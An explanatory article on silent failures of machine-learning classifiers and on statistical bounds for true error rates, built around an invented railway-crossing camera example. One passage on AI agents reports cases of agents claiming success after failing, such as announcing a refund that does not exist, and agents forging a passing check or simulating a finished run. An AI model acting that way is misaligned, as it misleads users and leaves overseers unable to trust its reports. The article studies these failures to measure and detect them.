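# Silent failure of machine-learning models: unflagged wrong predictions and measured error rates that understate real error

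## What counts as an error, a flag and a silent failure

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories after training on labelled examples. Every classifier in practical use is sometimes wrong. A wrong prediction is a silent failure if nothing warns the people who rely on it. Anyone who has to vouch for a classifier needs to know both how often it is wrong and how often it fails silently.

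In this invented example, a camera photographs a railway level crossing, where a road runs over the tracks. For each image, a classifier outputs "clear" or "not clear", and a train may proceed only on "clear". The developers have people label 2,000 images that were not used in training, then compare the labels with the classifier's outputs. The classifier is wrong on 20 images, a test error rate of 1.0%. Developers of real classifiers measure the accuracy they report in much the same way.

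### Test, true and operational error

The test error rate is the share of wrong predictions on a finite labelled test set. The railway cares about something else, the true error rate: the probability that the model is wrong on a case drawn at random from a stated population of cases. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, give the standard formulas:

True error: R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], for a pair (x, y) drawn from D

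Test error: R̂(h) = (number of test cases with h(x) ≠ y) / m

Here h is the model, x an image, y its correct label, D the population and m the size of the test set. Nobody can compute R(h) without the whole of D, so the test error serves as an estimate. Another 2,000 images from the same source might well produce 15 errors or 26, and confidence limits express how far the true rate could lie from the measured one. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, published in the Bell System Technical Journal in 1962, described the use of test-set proportions as the popular procedure and raised the question of how good such estimates are and how they improve with more samples.

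A true error rate applies only to its stated population. The same classifier has one true error rate on summer daylight images of a single crossing and another on images from a whole network in January. The operational error rate is the true error rate on the cases the model is used on. A test set estimates it only if the test images resemble those cases.

Two gaps therefore need separate treatment. A model usually does better on its training images than on new ones, because it has partly fitted the peculiarities of the training images. Developers can measure this gap between training and test error before they install the model, since both sets have labels. The gap between test error and operational error has other causes, such as snow, a dirty lens, or a type of lorry that was rare when the developers took the pictures, and it doesn't show up in the test results. If the training and test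 images come from the same dry summer, the two measured error rates can match and the classifier can still do badly in winter.

The literature uses the term "generalization error" inconsistently. In the 2021 survey it means the true error rate. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper with the same lead author, uses it for the gap between training and test error. Both papers treat operational error separately, and the 2019 paper adds that it could be higher than the test error.

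### Confidence scores and flags

Most systems designed to detect their own errors attach a confidence score to each prediction, which is meant to be low when the prediction is wrong. A neural network typically ends by converting its raw outputs into positive numbers, one for each category, that add up to one. The largest of these is usually used as the score. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still treat this "maximum softmax probability" as the baseline that any other score has to improve on.

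The designer then picks a threshold. The system accepts predictions whose scores reach the threshold and flags the rest. Flagging a prediction means withholding it, marking it as doubtful, or passing it to a person or a fallback system. At the crossing, a flagged image might go to a signaller with a video feed, or the signalling might treat it as "not clear". The system's coverage is the share of cases in which it accepts the prediction.

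*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to flag a prediction, ambiguity and novelty. An image is ambiguous when the model cannot recover the right answer from what the picture contains, for instance at dusk, when a dark car and a patch of shadow look alike. An image is novel when it is too unlike anything in the training set, such as a picture of an overturned hay trailer. Many common classifiers, including standard neural networks, learn only how labels depend on inputs, not which inputs are unusual. According to the paper, such a model can support flags for ambiguity but not for novelty, so the hay trailer may get a high score and pass without a flag.

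### The four outcomes

Suppose the threshold at the crossing flags 200 of the 2,000 test images, including 14 of the 20 with wrong predictions. Every image then falls into one of four cells.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 1,794 | 186 (false alarms) | 1,980 |
| Prediction wrong | 6 (silent failures) | 14 (caught errors) | 20 |
| Total | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |

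The flags catch 70% of the errors but also raise 186 false alarms. A signaller who checks every flagged image will find that the classifier classified 93% of them correctly, and may become less attentive as a result.

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, treat the same table as a test of the confidence score. They count a silent failure as a false negative because the score missed an error, which is easy to confuse with a false negative by the classifier itself. At the crossing, predicting "clear" with a car on the tracks could kill someone, while predicting "not clear" when the crossing is empty delays a train, and either mistake can be silent or flagged. The count of 20 errors combines both kinds of mistake, as does the count of 6, but a railway would want them counted separately.

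Whether an error is silent also depends on the confidence score and the threshold for flagging. Bungert and colleagues show one wrong prediction, on an image from a clinical centre that the training data did not cover, to which the softmax score gave low confidence and a rival score gave high confidence, so only the softmax score would have caught it. A stricter threshold at the crossing would flag more images and might catch some of the remaining 6, but if those 6 have scores near the top of the range, the system would have to flag nearly everything to catch them. Shin and Kim's paper is about such high-confidence errors.

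The 6 silent failures give two different rates, depending on the denominator. Dividing by all 2,000 cases gives a silent failure rate of 0.30%, while dividing by the 1,800 accepted predictions gives a selective risk of 0.33%. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, describe selective risk as the probability that a prediction is wrong given that the system accepted it. Their example is a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted. The silent failure rate, which they call generalized risk, is the probability that a prediction is both wrong and accepted, and it applies to any case that enters the system. It equals selective risk multiplied by coverage, here 0.33% × 90% = 0.30%.

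At 90% coverage, selective risk and the silent failure rate are close enough that confusing them would do little harm, but the gap widens when the system flags many more images. If a much stricter threshold flagged 1,000 images and left 3 silent failures among the other 1,000, selective risk would fall only from 0.33% to 0.30%, while the silent failure rate would halve to 0.15%. The signaller would have five times as many images to check. Papers also use the names inconsistently. Bungert and colleagues use "a silent failure rate" to describe the error rate among accepted cases averaged over all possible thresholds, which differs from both measures above.

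### Other uses of "silent failure"

So far, "silent failure" has described a single prediction. Many engineers also use the term for a deployed model that gets worse without anyone finding out. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) contrasts the hope that software will give a warning when its inputs change with the tendency of machine-learning systems to keep making predictions without one. The paper is about distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. If new lighting at the crossing raised the error rate from 1% to 4% and nobody found out for a month, the deterioration would be silent in this sense even if the threshold flagged most of the extra errors. The 6 silent failures in the table, by contrast, come from a model that has not deteriorated.

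Counts of this second kind of failure use larger units than a prediction, so the rates aren't comparable. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a driving system's perception network in 100 difficult simulated runs, each containing a great many predictions. The network missed its safety requirement in 31 runs, with no internal sign of trouble. A monitor, a component that runs beside the model and tries to flag its wrong outputs, detected 29 of the 31. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) counts public incidents and classes 19 of 36 as silent. The median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure faults and 120 hours for model drift, though there were only four incidents of each, and the selection favoured cases with documented harm. The limits of ordinary monitoring are probably part of the explanation. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy of faults in the servers that run language models, describes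 silent failures that pass every standard health check because those checks cover status codes and response times but not the content of the answer.

With AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through software tools, "silent failure" often means that the agent reports success after failing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer about a refund that isn't in the database. He separates such "false success" from "honest failure", where the agent admits that it could not finish or hands over to a person. Of 1,730 failed runs on a customer-service benchmark, he labelled 616 as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as ambiguous. He assigned the labels by matching phrases in the agent's last message, and human readers agreed with them on 91.5% of a sample of 200. Honest failure corresponds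 to a flagged error, but the flag is the agent's own account of its work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes agents that fabricated evidence of success by forging a passing check or simulating a finished run, mostly in open-ended tasks that had no automatic check.

The meaning of "silent failure" is still changing. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), a study of robot benchmarks, uses the term for a task that the robot completed but the benchmark's checker did not credit.

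The term "silent failure" clashes most awkwardly with its use in dependability engineering, where failing silently is a design goal. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a silent failure as one in which a system delivers no service at all, and a fail-silent system as one that, to an acceptable extent, fails only in that way. Designers want this because they can make the rest of the installation treat silence as a warning. If the camera unit at the crossing crashes and sends nothing, the signalling never receives "clear" and the train stops. A railway engineer who reads that a classifier "fails silently" could therefore easily take it as a recommendation. The paper's term for what machine-learning researchers call a silent failure is "unsignaled failure".

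### From the reject option to safety standards

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than today's neural networks. *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, a section of the computer vision bibliography VisionBib, credits C. K. Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition with introducing rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues start their history later, with 1970 papers by Chow and Hellman. Chow's 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rule for rejection and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection.

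A rule of this type minimizes expected loss. If an accepted error has a loss of 1, a flag has a loss of d, and the prediction is right with probability p, then accepting the prediction has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system should therefore flag whenever 1 − p is greater than d, which means whenever p is below 1 − d. If a silent failure at the crossing is 100 times as bad as a flag, d is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.99.

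Chow's rule requires p to be a real probability, which *Classification Reliability and Reject Option*, a set of university lecture slides, lists as a restrictive assumption. Calibration is how well a model meets this assumption. Often it is enough that wrong predictions get lower scores than right ones, because the designer can then set the threshold from test results. For example, in character recognition tests by NIST, the US standards institute, a system could supply one confidence number per image, and only the order of the numbers determined which answers to reject first.

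In 2019, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues compared machine learning with two automotive safety standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics, and ISO/PAS 21448, known as SOTIF, covers hazards from a system's performance limits. The researchers found gaps in five areas: design specification, transparency of the implementation, testing and verification, performance and robustness, and run-time monitoring. They put operational error under performance and robustness. Failure prediction comes under monitoring, because conventional monitors check for hardware errors, crashes and departures from the intended operating conditions, and a wrong prediction need not involve any of those. They also note that the network's own probabilities don't guarantee that a monitor will catch the error, since a network can be wrong with high confidence when the inputs shift.

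Under SOTIF, developers are also expected to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the crossing, the safety case would have to show that a wrong and unflagged "clear" is rare enough on the images the camera will actually take. The 6 in 2,000 would be one piece of evidence.

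## How to bound the true error rate from a finite test

Calculating an upper bound on the true error rate at the crossing from 20 errors in 2,000 test images requires a model of how much the error count varies from one test to the next.

### The binomial model

Suppose the developers draw n test images independently from the stated population and run a classifier that they fixed beforehand. (If they tried several classifiers on the same images and kept the best, its count would tend to come out too low.) The classifier then has the same probability p of being wrong on each draw, where p is the true error rate, and the number of errors K follows a binomial distribution:

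Pr[K = k] = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The last two factors give the probability of any one sequence of images with exactly k errors, and C(n, k) is the number of such sequences.

To get the standard error, score each image 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. A single score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent scores add up, so K has variance np(1 − p). Dividing K by n gives the test error rate, whose typical deviation from p is:

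Standard error of K/n = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 1% and n = 2,000, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points, or about 4.4 errors, so counts of 15 or 26 would be unremarkable. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many labelled images.

The test error rate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible tests equals p. But when errors are rare, most tests can still understate p. If many testers each try 500 cases on a model with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, about 61% of them (0.999^500) will see no errors and report a rate of zero. About 30% will see one error and report 0.2%, twice the true rate, and the remaining 9% will report 0.4% or more. The imbalance between low and high estimates mostly disappears once the expected number of errors reaches about 20. If the true rate at the crossing is 1%, for example, about 47% of tests with 2,000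 images would understate it and 44% would overstate it.

### Four ways to compute an interval

A method for computing 95% confidence intervals is meant to produce a range that contains the true error rate in 95% of repeated tests. The share of tests in which the range actually contains it is the interval's hit rate. Statisticians call this share "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of a classifier that flags some of its predictions.

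The textbook method is the normal approximation, or Wald interval. It treats the measured rate p̂ = k/n as normally distributed and plugs it into the standard error:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 20 errors in 2,000 images this gives 0.56% to 1.44%. The interval is easy to compute by hand and works well with thousands of cases and error rates that aren't extreme. But a test that happens to contain too few errors underestimates both p and the standard error, which makes the interval too narrow as well as too low. If the true rate is 1%, the whole interval lies below it in about 4% of tests with 2,000 images, instead of the intended 2.5%.

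The Wilson interval, from 1927, gets round this by computing the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from p̂. It keeps every p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives:

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

Because z² is close to 4, the centre is roughly the error rate the tester would have found with two more errors and two more correct predictions. The simpler Agresti–Coull interval adds these four imaginary cases and then applies the normal formula.

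The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower limit is the value at which k or more errors would have that probability. If the cases are independent, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The percentage is often well above 95%, which makes the interval somewhat wider than necessary.

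The Beta–Bernoulli interval is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p before the test. If the prior is uniform, then after k errors in n predictions p has a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. Given the prior, the true rate lies in this interval with 95% probability, which is the statement most people want to make. A confidence interval doesn't support that statement, because its 95% describes how often the method captures the true rate over repeated tests. The drawback of the Bayesian interval is having to justify the prior. A uniform prior gives an error rate between 50% and 51% as much weight as one between 0% and 1%, although developers of a working classifier would expect the lower range to be more likely. With 2,000 images, using a uniform prior makes very little difference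 to the interval.

| Method (two-sided, 95%) | 20 errors in 2,000 | No errors in 2,000 | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.56% to 1.44% | 0% to 0% | Simple to compute |
| Wilson | 0.65% to 1.54% | 0% to 0.19% | Hit rate close to 95% without much extra width |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.61% to 1.54% | 0% to 0.18% | Hit rate of at least 95% guaranteed |
| Beta–Bernoulli, uniform prior | 0.65% to 1.54% | 0.001% to 0.18% | Direct probability statement, easy to extend |

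The railway has little use for the lower limit, so it can use a one-sided upper bound, which puts the whole 5% allowance for error on the upper side. The Clopper–Pearson version of this bound is about 1.45%. If the true rate were 1.45%, a test with 2,000 images would give 20 errors or fewer only 5% of the time. A railway that could tolerate a rate of 1.2% therefore couldn't claim from this test that the classifier meets that requirement, even though the measured rate is 1.0%. Clopper–Pearson seems the natural choice for a bound that someone will have to defend, since its guarantee holds whatever the true rate is.

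The n in these formulas must be the number of cases that could have produced the error being measured. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, makes this point about rare categories, where a large test set may contain very few relevant cases. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 images show something on the tracks, and the classifier calls 3 of those "clear". The measured rate of this dangerous mistake is again 1.0%, but with n = 300 the one-sided upper bound is about 2.6%. The same method gives an upper bound on the rate of silent failures from the 6 observed, as long as nobody chose the flagging threshold using the same images.

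### Hit rates in simulations

Statisticians have long warned against the normal interval. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) called the rate at which it contains the true value chaotic and found the usual textbook rules for when to use it misleading. They recommended the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval (a Bayesian one with a different prior) for small tests, and Agresti–Coull for larger ones. In *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002), they showed that three of the alternatives are also shorter than the normal interval on average, except when p is near 0 or 1. Most classifiers good enough to deploy fall under that exception, where the normal interval is short because it leaves out values it should include.

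The same problem now arises with language models, which developers increasingly test on small sets of difficult, expensive questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated such tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 values of a model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each value generated 200 test results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often the intervals from several methods contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval did so only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level at every size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either over the Clopper–Pearson interval, which they consider too wide.

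The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it can be much larger for a classifier that is right 99% of the time. With a true error rate of 1% and 100 test images, the binomial formula gives a 37% chance of seeing no errors. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the normal interval shrinks to the single point 0% and misses the true rate. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals in real results on a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15. Some other normal intervals on these tests extended past 100% accuracy.

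Anglin obtained similar figures in simulations for text classifiers. At a true accuracy of 95%, the normal interval contained the true value about 66% of the time with 20 cases and 40% with 10. The basic bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test results and measures how the error rate varies among them, did no better, because if the test contains no errors, neither does any sample drawn from it. Anglin fixes this by adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct prediction to the test results before resampling.

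The normal interval is still in use. *AdaPlanBench* (2026), which tests planning by language models on 307 cases, reports it. With that many cases, the interval probably causes little error for a model that gets half of them right, but it would be a poor choice for one that gets nearly all of them right. Many papers give no interval at all. In an informal search of psychology articles that reported how well language models classify text, Anglin found that fewer than half included any measure of uncertainty.

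### No errors at all

If the classifier had made no errors in its 2,000 images, there would be a simple formula for the upper bound. The probability of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a test of n independent cases finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. The bound is 0.15% for 2,000 images and 0.6% for 500 cases. If the true rate is 0.1%, about 61% of testers who each check 500 cases will see no errors, but they still can't rule out a rate six times the true one. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases in a row without an error, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

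One error raises the bound to about 4.7/n and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so a tester who planned 3,000 cases and finds one error needs about 4,700 in total to make the same claim. The tester can't simply keep adding cases until the bound is low enough, because n is no longer fixed if the results determine when to stop, and the 95% guarantee no longer holds. The rule of three gives a one-sided bound. The upper limit of a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval leaves only 2.5% above it, so with no errors it is about 3.7/n, which is the 0.18% in the table.

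### Hoeffding's inequality

Machine-learning theory often uses a different bound, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For n independent scores that all lie between 0 and 1, with true mean p and measured mean p̂:

Pr[p − p̂ ≥ ε] ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a margin of ε = √(ln 20/(2n)), or roughly √(1.5/n). For 2,000 images the margin is 2.7 percentage points, so the upper bound on the crossing's error rate is 3.7%, compared with 1.45% from the binomial calculation. To match the binomial margin of 0.45 points, the developers would need about 74,000 images, 37 times as many as they have. The gap is even larger when a test finds no errors. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 then takes 3,000 cases with the rule of three and about 1.5 million with Hoeffding's inequality.

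Hoeffding's inequality gives such a loose bound here because it doesn't use the fact that the error rate is low. Its margin has to be wide enough for p = 50%, where a right-or-wrong score has its largest possible variance, 0.25. At p = 1% the variance is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. There is no good reason to use the inequality for a plain error count, but it also works for scores that aren't simply right or wrong. If the railway scored a wrong "clear" as 1 and a wrong "not clear" as 0.01, the total would no longer follow a binomial distribution, but the inequality would still bound the true mean score.

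### Images that are not independent

Every method so far assumes independent cases, but test images from a camera are rarely independent. Suppose the 2,000 images come from 200 video clips, with 10 frames from each. If the classifier gets one frame wrong because of a shadow on the road, it will probably get the next frame wrong too, so the second frame adds little information.

The design effect, which Anglin takes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s, says how much the variance grows. Let m be the number of frames per clip and r the correlation between the scores of two frames from the same clip. If one score has variance v, the total for a clip has variance mv from the individual frames plus m(m − 1)rv from the pairs, which is mv × (1 + (m − 1)r). Independent frames would give only mv, so:

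Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Effective number of cases = n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

With m = 10 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 2,000 images provide about as much information as 540 independent ones. The standard error nearly doubles, from 0.22 to 0.43 percentage points. Putting 540 cases and the same 1.0% error rate into the Clopper–Pearson formula raises the one-sided upper bound from 1.45% to about 2.0%.

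Labelling more frames from the same clips hardly helps. At r = 0.3, ten frames from one clip count as 2.7 independent images, a hundred count as 3.3, and no number of frames counts as more than 1/r. It would be much better to spend the labelling budget on more clips with fewer frames each. In Anglin's example, with 400 labelled texts, a correlation of 0.1 and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is ±4.3 points if each author contributes 10 texts and ±9.3 points if each contributes 50.

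The developers don't have to guess r if they know which frames belong together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that works directly from the scores. It starts with the usual variance and adds a term for every pair of cases in the same cluster:

Clustered variance = usual variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄), summed over all ordered pairs i ≠ j in the same cluster

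Here sᵢ is the score of case i and s̄ is the average score. The test error rate is 1.0% however the 20 errors at the crossing are spread across clips, but the clustered standard error changes. If the errors came from 20 different clips, it would be 0.21 percentage points, slightly below the ordinary standard error. If every case in two clips was an error and the other 198 clips had none, it would be 0.70 points.

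Miller found that the size of the correction varied widely across real tests of language models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions are equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Using the design effect formula, the MGSM ratio implies an r of about 0.28, so a value near the 0.3 assumed for the video clips does occur in practice, though in a very different kind of test.

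A confidence interval that ignores clustering can miss the true accuracy far more often than its nominal level implies. Anglin simulated classifiers with an average accuracy of 90% on about 30 texts from each of 5 to 50 people, with a correlation of about 0.11. A nominal 95% Agresti–Coull interval that treated all the texts as independent contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, replacing n with the effective number of cases raised coverage to 93.0%, and a further correction for the small number of people raised it to 94.7%. The further correction hardly matters with 200 clips but would matter with 20.

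Bowyer and colleagues are more pessimistic about such repairs. In their simulations with few questions, Miller's clustered normal intervals did not achieve their stated coverage, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters did. They knew of no readily available non-Bayesian alternative. Their Bayesian model had an advantage in the main experiment because it used the same assumptions that had generated the data, but it also did well when they changed the distribution of accuracies. Anglin's results suggest that non-Bayesian methods are less lacking than they thought, because Anglin's corrected intervals come from 1990s survey statistics and take only a few extra lines of arithmetic.

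A cruder method is to reduce each cluster to a single result. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) takes the majority outcome for each person across repeated recordings, then computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the proportion. At the crossing, the developers could count a clip as wrong if any of its frames is wrong and report errors per clip. This discards some information but doesn't require an estimate of r.

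When a model makes no errors on a test, every frame has the same score, so the data contain no information about how errors cluster within clips. For 2,000 frames, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of 0.15% if the frames are independent, 0.55% if the correlation within clips (r) is 0.3, and 1.5% if each clip counts as one case. The developers would have to justify their choice of assumption with other evidence, such as errors on earlier test sets.

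### Repeated runs

The crossing classifier always gives the same output for the same image. A language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so it may answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Its true error rate is therefore an average over both questions and runs.

Running each question several times makes the estimate more precise, but only up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions, V, and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers, W. With n questions and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

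(V + W/R)/n

More runs per question reduce W/R but do not change V. In Miller's example, the probability of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. More runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds, so any larger reduction requires new questions.

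If a test runs each of 500 questions 10 times, the tester should average the runs of each question first and compute the standard error from the 500 averages. The runs of one question form a cluster, like the frames of a video clip, and counting them as 5,000 independent cases can make the interval much too narrow. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) had language models play games repeatedly from the same prompts. When it resampled whole groups of related runs, the intervals for individual models were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that treated every run as independent, and those for the pooled results were 7.6 times as wide.

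Miller advises against trying to get rid of W by turning down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. At temperature zero, a model that would have answered a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time always answers it correctly, and a model that would have done so 40% of the time never does. In an example like the one above, this raises V from 1/12 to 1/4, which is as large as the original V and W together. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, and the tester has then measured a different system from the one people will use.

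### Comparing two models

Overlapping intervals are a poor guide to whether one model is better than another if both were tested on the same examples. Suppose the old version of the crossing classifier makes 20 errors and a new version makes 12 on the same 2,000 images, with 11 errors in common. Treated as results from separate tests, these counts are not clearly different, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. But the new version corrected 9 images and spoiled only 1, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Miller recommends such paired comparisons wherever possible, because different models tend to get the same questions wrong.

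Published rankings rarely come with this kind of analysis. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library for it and uses the library to reanalyse a table from Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models. The table lists the accuracy of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, with scores from 69.4% to 89.9%. Nine models give 36 pairwise comparisons, and if all nine were equally good, one or two comparisons would still be expected to look significant at the 5% level. Chandrahas therefore applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of the 36 p-values by 36, the next by 35 and so on. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good.) After the correction, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking, those of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, were not significant.

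All three gaps narrowly missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.065 against a limit of 0.05. Without the correction, each would have been significant, since a standard test on the published averages gives p-values between about 0.02 and 0.03. Chandrahas had only those averages and had to construct artificial lists of right and wrong answers to match them, which ruled out a paired test. Chandrahas argues that 3 is therefore an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps, because pairing would probably make more of the gaps significant. That is plausible for the effect of pairing, but the artificial lists also treat all 14,042 questions as independent. If the models' relative strengths vary from subject to subject, the real uncertainty is larger and more gaps could be non-significant. Chandrahas attributes Miller's threefold increase in the standard error to repeated runs,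 but Miller measured it on questions that share a passage, so it can apply even to a model that gives the same answers every time.

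## What to do when the acceptable error rate is too low to observe

The model made 20 errors on the crossing's 2,000 test images, enough to estimate an error rate of about 1%. The most serious error is an unflagged "clear" when a vehicle is on the tracks, which a railway might accept only once in a million cases. At that rate, a test with 2,000 images will almost certainly contain no such error. It would probably contain none at a rate of 1 in 10,000 either, so finding none hardly helps to distinguish the two rates.

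### Counting failure-free cases

Solving the equation behind the rule of three for n gives the number of independent, failure-free cases needed to support a rate p at confidence level C:

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C)/p

If a test of n independent cases contains no failures, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3.0/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. If it contains one failure, the bounds are about 4.7/n and 6.6/n.

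| Rate to support | No failures, 95% | No failures, 99% | One failure, 95% | One failure, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 470 | 660 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 | 6,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 | 66,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 | 660,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 6.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.6 billion |

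Raising the confidence level takes fairly few extra cases, but every tenfold reduction in the acceptable error rate takes ten times as many. If 100 trains a day use the crossing, one camera needs 82 years to collect 3 million cases. A thousand crossings could collect that many in a month, but they would need 82 years to collect 3 billion. Someone would also have to establish what was really on the tracks in each case.

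A good system can easily fail a test that allows no failures. If its true failure rate is half the target, it has a 22% chance of passing the 95% test. At a tenth of the target, the chance is still just 74%. A test planned from the start to allow one failure, with the larger number of cases this requires, raises these chances to 31% and 92%.

Developers who find a failure will usually want to fix it, which creates a different system. Cases the old version handled correctly count as evidence for the new version only if the fix introduced no new failures. This is hard to show for an image classifier, because retraining it on the image it got wrong can change its output on many others.

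### Why testing alone can't support ultra-low rates

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of testing for conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start from the premise that someone should have to demonstrate that a system meets any numerical safety requirement. Their main example is the civil aircraft limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

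They then give the tester the best possible conditions. The test matches real use, the failure rate stays constant, and the system runs for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no prior knowledge, whom they represent by a flat prior over failure rates, the result is:

Pr[no failure in the next t hours] = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, we can therefore give only even odds of another thousand. To give even odds of a billion hours without a failure, we would need a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

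Observers usually have some belief about a system's reliability before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini therefore asked what an observer would need to believe beforehand to give a system a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after a test of only 1,000 hours. In one of their solutions, the observer already put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

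A development method's good record does only a little to justify such a strong prior. If the method has produced n adequate systems in n attempts, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that the next system is adequate is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next system is inadequate. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real software and surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all this evidence would support somewhat stronger claims, but nowhere near one failure in a billion hours.

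*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Their example is a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies of the system running at once, a single failure would take about 114 years to appear, on average.

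Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could extrapolate from how failures become rarer as they remove bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. Extending that trend, Butler and Finelli estimated that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

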